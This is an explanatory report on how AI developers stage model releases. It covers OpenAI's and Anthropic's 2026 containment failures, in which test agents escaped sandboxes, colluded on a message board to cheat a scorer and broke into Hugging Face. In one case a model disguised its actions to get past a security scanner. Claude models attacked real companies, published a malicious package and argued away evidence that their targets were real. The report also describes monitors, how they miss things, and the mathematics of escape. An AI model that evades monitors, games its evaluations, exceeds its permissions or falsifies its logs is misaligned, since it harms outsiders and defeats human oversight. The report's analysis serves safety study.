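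Internal use is good at finding common failures and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose that 1,000 employees each run 20 sessions. If a failure happens once in 10,000 sessions, independently each time, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If it happens once in a million sessions, the chance is about 2%. Employees also seldom try to make a model do harm, so their sessions are weak evidence of what a malicious user could make it do.

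In 2026 this stage caught a problem with the long-running model from the contest incident. OpenAI was trialling the model, which had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, with some of its staff. In another incident from that trial, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner and openly told the user that this was the purpose.

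Each step in that sequence could look acceptable on its own, and the existing controls checked only one action at a time. OpenAI withdrew access and built a monitor that reviews the session as a whole. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a session went on, so it trained the model to remember them for longer. OpenAI reports that when a model improved on the new tests built from these failures, it also behaved more safely in real use. That is better evidence for a test than most developers can offer, but tests built from past failures are likely to miss new kinds of failure.

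In OpenAI's reruns before it restored access, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though the company gave no figures. It judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Low severity is too mild a rating for the second case, because only luck prevented the damage.

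By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in several weeks of renewed internal deployment. In the research stage, however, it had been handling the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident since 5 July.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), praised OpenAI for pausing and for describing the failures in detail, but objected that monitors and better memory do not change what the model is disposed to do. If it will get round its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task, a monitor only limits how often it succeeds. OpenAI would probably not dispute this, since it uses layers of protection because it cannot yet rely on alignment. They disagree about whether a company should build stronger models in the meantime.

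### Public release, in full or in part

After release, a model has more users and is used for more kinds of tasks, and some users will try to make it do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more safety tests before release, including automated attacks on its most advanced models, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal deployment to see whether the model's underlying behaviour has changed.

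After release, OpenAI relies partly on investigating misuse. AI agents and human reviewers look for accounts involved in cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, or *distillation* (copying a model by training another on its output). They also look for cases where the model itself misbehaved. An investigator can combine evidence from several accounts, while a filter that checks a single request has much less information.

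A developer can also release a model to only some people. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that do useful work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

This arrangement began in June 2026 with version 5. When a user of Fable 5 asked about certain sensitive topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic had deliberately made the safeguards too sensitive so that it could release the model quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they sometimes caught harmless questions but activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists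 and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

OpenAI's stages determine when people get a model, whereas Anthropic's two versions give different people different abilities at the same time. OpenAI also varies abilities by user, offering stronger ones to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak and to vetted life scientists through one called Rosalind.

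Splitting access lets defenders use a model's full abilities to repair software without giving the same abilities to attackers. But only the safeguards separate the two versions, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards has access to the model that Anthropic gives only to approved organisations. The safeguards are also meant to stop people from misusing the model, and they do much less to stop the model from doing something harmful on its own initiative during an ordinary task.

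### Time to adapt, and the risk before release

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release AI in steps, so that society can adjust to one level of ability before the next arrives and developers can learn about risks that no laboratory test would have shown. The argument is strongest for harms that appear only when many people use a system, like the flood of excellent job applications described earlier. An early, limited release can reveal such a harm while it is still small.

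Releasing AI in steps works only if the steps are small and far enough apart. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by 5.1, and then 5.2 on 9 November. A school that revises its exam rules once a year would have faced three versions before its next revision.

The argument also assumes that the public models are close to the best ones that exist. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, questioned this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, when outsiders know least about them. Apollo was worried about two things that a check at public release would come too late to prevent: a misaligned system might help to build its own successors, and a company might gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed.

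OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company had just paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold and was rewriting safety rules it considered out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

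One of those rules, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave a model this rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. But in July, Fortune (2026) had already asked whether the models that broke into Hugging Face met the definition. OpenAI did not answer. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they did. If Johnson was right, the rating came too late, because a model had already reached the Critical level in the research stage, before anyone had rated it.

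On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. The trade press soon covered the story, for instance in Farrell's *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (2026). OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

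In its reply, Anthropic addresses the main point of the objection. Some of the employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from malicious users, but it would leave the models at the stage where they can read source code and reach internal systems, without the outside testing that comes with a public release.

### Who can check from outside

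Outsiders can now see the earlier stages. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessors, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic requires the evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Two other organisations, SecureBio and Accenture, also evaluate its work.

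METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that access is not enough by itself and that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

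In September, the news site that carries 卜's article reported that OpenAI would also let outside organisations assess safety while it trains and develops its models.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR has less power. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings. Publishing still helps, because a company will find it harder to approve a model without proper scrutiny if someone on site can tell the public about it.

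Public authorities have more power, though they have used it less regularly. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure, state attorneys general obtained commitments from it on safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover OpenAI's choices around the Hugging Face break-in, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume training, and that the nonprofit has to answer for them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

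### A gate for the whole industry

A company that stops at its own safety checkpoint may fall behind competitors that continue. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that all the leading developers adopt the same limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise them as confidence in safety grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model.

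To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and notes the probability, p₁ to p_N, that the model gave to each correct token in advance:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. If the probability is 1/5, the perplexity is 5. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

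This measure is useful because it gives one number for very different models, but predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable.

Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to the limit could therefore keep improving its agents without changing their perplexity. The shared gate would not detect this additional training, even though it is the kind for which OpenAI wants safety cases.

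Even a perfect measure would only tell developers when to stop and check. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it (ai-today.org, 2026, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*). Developers would also have to agree on who reviews that evidence and who can order a pause.

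## OpenAI's test environments in 2026 and the offline copy of the web

OpenAI wrote many of these rules after its own containment failed. Between May and September 2026, models that it was training or testing reached the internet at least three times, and in July they broke into another company's servers. OpenAI halted part of its work twice, then rebuilt the environment so that models practise on stored copies of web pages.

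### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to reach a hidden piece of data, the *flag*, which proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do and what safeguards they would need after release. It ran them without some of the safeguards its public models have. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI had not given it internet access or a way to contact other agents.

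However, the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. Flaws in that service, some of them previously unknown, let the agents exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. By 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks had set up a message board. They looked for help on outside websites, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its staff messaging system. From 13 July they attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of research computers.

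A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. The agents also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

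An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Most of the agents never took part, so a developer who watched a few dozen at random might have seen nothing wrong.

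### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR found that they mostly had the answers already. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

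OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. This is compatible with the other account, because the agents were trying to cheat throughout and only their idea of what cheating required changed.

The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR explains that some tasks were impossible because the flaw in the program could not be used in the way the task demanded, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. An agent given such a task could only fail or cheat, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. Their training had made matters worse, because one of the training runs behind the research model rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during the run.

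Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another stopped because Hugging Face was not part of its task, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Others called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had designed the test for individual agents, so it did not measure how they would respond to pressure from each other.

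METR based its conclusions on only six days at OpenAI by two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier incidents in training or most of the attack on OpenAI's network. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked, an agent had falsified the record of some of its own commands. The falsifications were small, but Babcock and colleagues had this kind of tampering in mind ten years earlier when they required a container to protect its logs.

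### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first known message, a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. By the end of June, agents had administrator rights over the shared service.

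On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new board.

OpenAI repaired the service without finding out why its agents kept attacking it, then gave the same research model the same kind of task, with the same reasons to cheat. It should have explained the agents' behaviour before restarting. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

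OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the problem. They check the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and they already covered many training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

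In another experiment after the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. The model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, but that may not be enough in a large test. If a hundredfold reduction had cut the 700 attackers to seven, those seven could still have broken in, and a single agent started the message board.

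Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse requests. A model that refuses to help with hacking will score badly on a hacking test even if it is highly capable, and the developer will underestimate it. But a monitor that only observes the model does not lower its score, so OpenAI could have kept one on without distorting the result.

### The pauses of August and September

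After discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a safer, more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in addition to these restrictions.

OpenAI's new security rules required network controls that would keep a model off the internet even if one part of the system failed. Staff were also expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false.

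程 (2026) reports in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that on 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced these rules, a research model found a gap in the network's configuration and contacted an outside chatbot. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, which was about two hours past their own deadline if this was an alert of the most serious kind.

OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed work on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The second incident did far less damage than the first, but it is stronger evidence that containment is hard, because OpenAI was already looking for this kind of failure.

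### A web without a connection

During training, OpenAI's models now use a stored version of the web, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* after the company announced the change on 23 October. The models still do web tasks because, as 程 explains, they have to practise finding information and operating websites, or their training no longer resembles the work they will do later.

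APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes how OpenAI's offline copy of the web works. OpenAI saves a large number of web pages and indexes them. When a model searches, it gets results from this index, and when it opens a page, it gets the saved copy. The pages can be real, but no request leaves the environment. OpenAI uses this setup for all reinforcement learning on its frontier models.

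Kurfürst (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, notes in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* that people at AI companies had recently called development without the internet almost infeasible. OpenAI has shown that a rich company can do it, but a university group or a small evaluator may find it much harder to build and maintain an offline copy of the web.

Several barriers surround the stored web. A model's code runs in a container inside a virtual machine. Firewalls and access rules around the server restrict its connections to the internet and to OpenAI's other systems, in case a model takes over the whole server.

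In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system that works alongside these barriers. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automatic investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning over the whole session. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If staff then take another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, an agent could have about an hour to act. That would have been soon enough for the Hugging Face attack, which took days, but it may be too slow for an agent that needs only minutes.

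OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the environment continually. In some of these tests, OpenAI assumes that the inner barriers have already failed. It gives the attacking agent full control of a server in a separate copy of the environment, along with source code and technical documents, and sees whether the agent can reach the internet. This tests the outer barrier directly, which attacks starting from the innermost barrier would rarely do. The tests revealed weaknesses, which OpenAI then addressed.

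OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The company also moved staff from other work to security and alignment, and it describes "great cost and delays" to its research.

### What three barriers are worth

Babcock and colleagues wanted layers that no single flaw could defeat, and an example with three barriers shows how much that condition matters. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each barrier fails in 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same attack is

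0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that the barriers have something in common, such as a login system that can switch off each of them, and that a flaw in it defeats all three in 0.1% of attacks. The probability of escape is then about

0.001 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Almost all the risk now comes from the shared flaw. A fourth barrier that depends on the same login system would hardly help, whereas removing the dependence would make the design about a thousand times safer.

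Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape per attempt may be too high, because AI agents can make thousands of attempts. The table gives the probability of at least one escape for different numbers of independent attempts, calculated the same way as the chance of seeing a rare failure during internal use.

| Attempts | Independent barriers | Barriers with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
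| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | more than 99.99% |

If each of the 1,200 agents on the July message board tried to escape once, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 0.12% with independent barriers and about 70% with barriers that shared the flaw.

Real attackers can do better than the table suggests, because the table assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning. Suppose an agent that gets past one barrier can stay there while it works on the next. At a 1% chance per attempt, it needs 100 attempts on average for each barrier, or about 300 for all three. If it had to start over after every failure, it would need a million on average.

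Agents used the message board to tell each other about the weaknesses they found, so new agents could continue from there. A barrier that usually holds is therefore much more effective if somebody notices the attempts and makes the attacker start over. OpenAI's rebuild in early July might have done this, but the agents could still find new flaws and build another board within days.

The table also treats the shared flaw as a matter of chance in each attack, but a software flaw is present in every attack until somebody repairs it. OpenAI therefore has to find it before a model under test does, which is the best argument for having strong models attack the containment continuously. This works only as long as the models under test are not much better at finding flaws than the models OpenAI uses to look for them.

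### What a stored web cannot teach or reveal

Models can use saved web pages to learn to find facts, compare sources and follow links, but these pages are less useful for learning to act. On the live web, a model booking a train ticket may find that the last seat was sold while it was filling in the form, or that the website requires a code from the customer's phone. The model can't practise handling these problems on a saved copy of the booking page, because the copy can't process a booking. Models can also learn bad habits from saved pages, such as assuming that a page will be the same when they return to it.

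Developers can fill part of this gap with working imitations of websites. APPSO cites WebArena, an independent research project that runs its own shop, forum and software-development site with realistic data. If a task is to create a new software project, WebArena checks whether the project now exists on the site. But somebody has to build each site, and no collection of them will have the variety of the real web.

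The offline copy of the web also has no people to react to what a model does. No one replies angrily to a forum post, and no website owner blocks the model for sending too many requests. The pages may contain text written to trick AI agents, but whoever wrote it cannot see that a trick has failed and try another.

Training a model offline also limits what OpenAI can learn about it. In July, agents with internet access used it to attack strangers. A model trained offline has no opportunity to do this, so good behavior in training is little evidence of what it would do with a real connection. The model first gets a real connection in internal deployment. Offline training is safer, but it leaves OpenAI with more to find out in later tests.

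A capable model may also notice that the web is a copy, because searches return nothing after a certain date and some links lead to pages that nobody saved. It may then conclude that it is in a test.

With an offline copy, every model gets the same pages, so OpenAI can compare results. OpenAI can also see exactly what a model has read and keep a test's own research paper and code out of the collection. The agents in July had read both online and got their mistaken belief about the scorer from them.

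The UK's AISI gave up some isolation for realism in a hacking test that began on 25 July, which put people outside the test at risk. It gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker, according to OpenAI, which had a model in the test. AISI had told the agents which systems were off limits, but it later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving the OpenAI model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) adds that agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

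### Whether better sandboxes are enough

After the July incident, security experts told Alspach (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that developers might have to test the most capable models in fully sealed environments, because OpenAI's agents had got past ordinary network restrictions. When OpenAI announced its offline environment in October, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News made a similar suggestion, asking why the company did not simply unplug the network cable.

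According to APPSO, OpenAI says the environment still needs some outside connections to collect performance data, keep logs and check users' identities. Large computer systems do work this way today, but a company could put these services inside the sealed area, at considerable expense. Even then, sealing the environment would not be enough, because the model eventually has to leave it.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who tries not to work on AI, presents himself as a referee of the dispute. He begins with OpenAI's record, which he thinks is poor. A team saw an agent using the message board in May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only when the shared service crashed, and even then it did not fix a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks.

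These facts support the view that sandboxes can work if their owners run them properly. On this view, the July incident was an ordinary security failure with an unusual attacker, and prompt repairs, working monitors and a quick response to the first warning would have prevented most of the harm.

Others doubt that any sandbox can hold a sufficiently capable model, and they also have evidence. OpenAI had tested and validated the July sandbox, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about and so nobody could have fixed in time. The September incident happened after weeks of extra security work. Anthropic and Google also found that their models had attacked real systems during tests. Green suspects that the known cases may be a small share of the total, because outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites.

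Both sides are partly right. Better security practice would probably have shortened the incident from two months to a few days or less. It is much less clear that better practice would have prevented the first escape, and a stronger model might need only one escape.

Green also mentions the danger of hidden instructions that copy themselves from one model to the next. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on such instructions, although Green has seen no case outside research. Barriers around a computer do little to stop the instructions because they travel in ordinary text, which, as Chalmers argued, a useful container has to let out.

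Besides isolating its models, OpenAI has since July been training them to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible. This may help more than another barrier would, because most of the agents' discussions in July concerned tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, and an agent that reports an impossible task has no need to cheat on it. But a model's good behaviour is hard to verify, so the barriers have to be strong enough to hold even if the training fails.

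The Australian government reached a similar view in *Securing AI testing environments*, its guidance of 12 November 2026 for organisations that test AI's hacking abilities. The guidance covers tests in which agents can run code or use networks and credentials, and tests with weakened safeguards. It warns testers not to rely only on a model's instructions or built-in safeguards. In AISI's test, for example, some agents went beyond the limits even though the instructions named the forbidden systems.

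The guidance advises organisations to work out before a test how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. It also advises them to give the agent as few permissions as possible, with credentials that expire soon and that staff can cancel at once. For the July test, working out the possible misuse would have meant asking what thousands of agents could do with a service they all shared.

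The guidance also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate the system. These checks take few resources compared with building an offline copy of the web. A rehearsal before a model was on the internet could have revealed the slow shutdown seen in September.

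## Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and models that misjudge what is real

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. A much wider search later found no others as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* disclosed the fourth incident in September and changed Anthropic's view of the first three.

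OpenAI's agents had needed software flaws to get out of their sandboxes, but Claude found an open connection. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, machines that Anthropic thought were sealed had internet access. As in OpenAI's July test, each model had to find a flag, this time by breaking into a fictional company's computer. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access but did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack.

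### The four incidents

The earliest incident happened in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the run because the task was now impossible. The command for ending it did not work. The model tried to end the run seven more times, but it also searched for other machines, took control of one that belonged to an outsider and read someone's personal information.

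Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the right target, a fictional company, without making progress. The company had almost the same name as a real one, so the model found the real company's website and attacked that. It did this in four runs. In the worst, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.

An unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application. Much later, it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

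Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, for the fictional company to install. Opening an account required an email address, and the model spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number and for money to pay for one. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that examine new packages. One firm's system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

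By the end of July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in the first announcement. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Meta and Google had similar cases, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AISI. Meta's case involved an outside company's misconfigured test of the model Muse Spark 1.1. In the other case, Google's model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

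### How the models explained the evidence away

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, although they were genuine, and it took the computers' clocks, which correctly showed the year 2026, as proof of staging. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

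To test whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output it had received during the run, without any context. The fresh copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of the total.

Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Just after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. This share fell to about 15% some 180 actions later, and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, even though it had seen more and more evidence in between that it was on the real internet.

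In a further experiment, Anthropic rewound the run to just before the model committed to its plan and edited the latest output to look more obviously real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

Blunt statements worked better. When Anthropic inserted a line saying the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time immediately after it read the reminder, and 40% of the time three turns later.

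The research model ran many tests to find out where it was before deciding that somebody had built a replica of the entire internet. It counted 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while fresh copies of the model counted 66%. In July, Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. The September experiments weaken those grounds, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

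Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to enter the system, but when asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

### Mistaken or misaligned

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the "harness" is the software that runs a test). Its main reason was that the models had sincerely, and arguably reasonably, believed that real systems were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this, writing that it should not have relied on what Claude said about its own beliefs. It now finds two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task when that could do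 harm.

The evidence strongly supports biased reasoning as a description of the model's behaviour, but is weaker on what the model believed. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools' output included some sign that the environment was real. But the tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

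Recklessness is easier to establish, because it does not depend on whether the model was sincere. Let p be the probability that the target is real, H the harm if it is, and B the benefit of capturing the flag. Going ahead makes sense only if

B > p × H

or, put differently, if the harm is less than 1/p times the benefit. At one point Mythos 5 put p at 5%, so the harm had to be less than 20 times the benefit. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing in that case, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2%, which raises the limit to between 50 and 100 times. Breaking into strangers' computers is surely more than 100 times as bad as failing a practice exercise. The model's own numbers told it to stop.

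### Whether the tests were to blame

Some people read these incidents mainly as failures of test design. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had said the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about the attacker, and McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic agrees that none of this would have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed. The test conditions also made trouble more likely. Two of the four targets became unreachable partway through, one model could not quit, another had a target with a real company's name, and all the models had false information about the internet.

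One of Anthropic's experiments supports this reading. Anthropic reran the research model's test with a command that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time the model lost its target, it used the command within four turns.

AISI's test in July suggests that the test design was not the whole explanation, and that correcting the false statement may not have prevented the attacks. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger into accepting it. UK AISI attributes 17 of the 19 events in that test to Mythos 5, but The Record quotes the institute as saying that its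 own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

Different models also behave very differently in the same test, which suggests that the tests alone are not to blame. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the models could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. In Anthropic's replica of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

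Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the attack on the software project with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs.

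Test design can explain why real people were exposed and why the models had no honest way to finish, but not why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the others. Training is part of the reason. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly lower, so Anthropic released it, a choice the company now calls a mistake.

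Anthropic's pre-release tests did not detect the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had rated the two models' behaviour as roughly comparable, but it had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the incident too. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, and it flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half. If a model has convinced itself that it is doing nothing wrong, its reasoning won't show any intent to do wrong.

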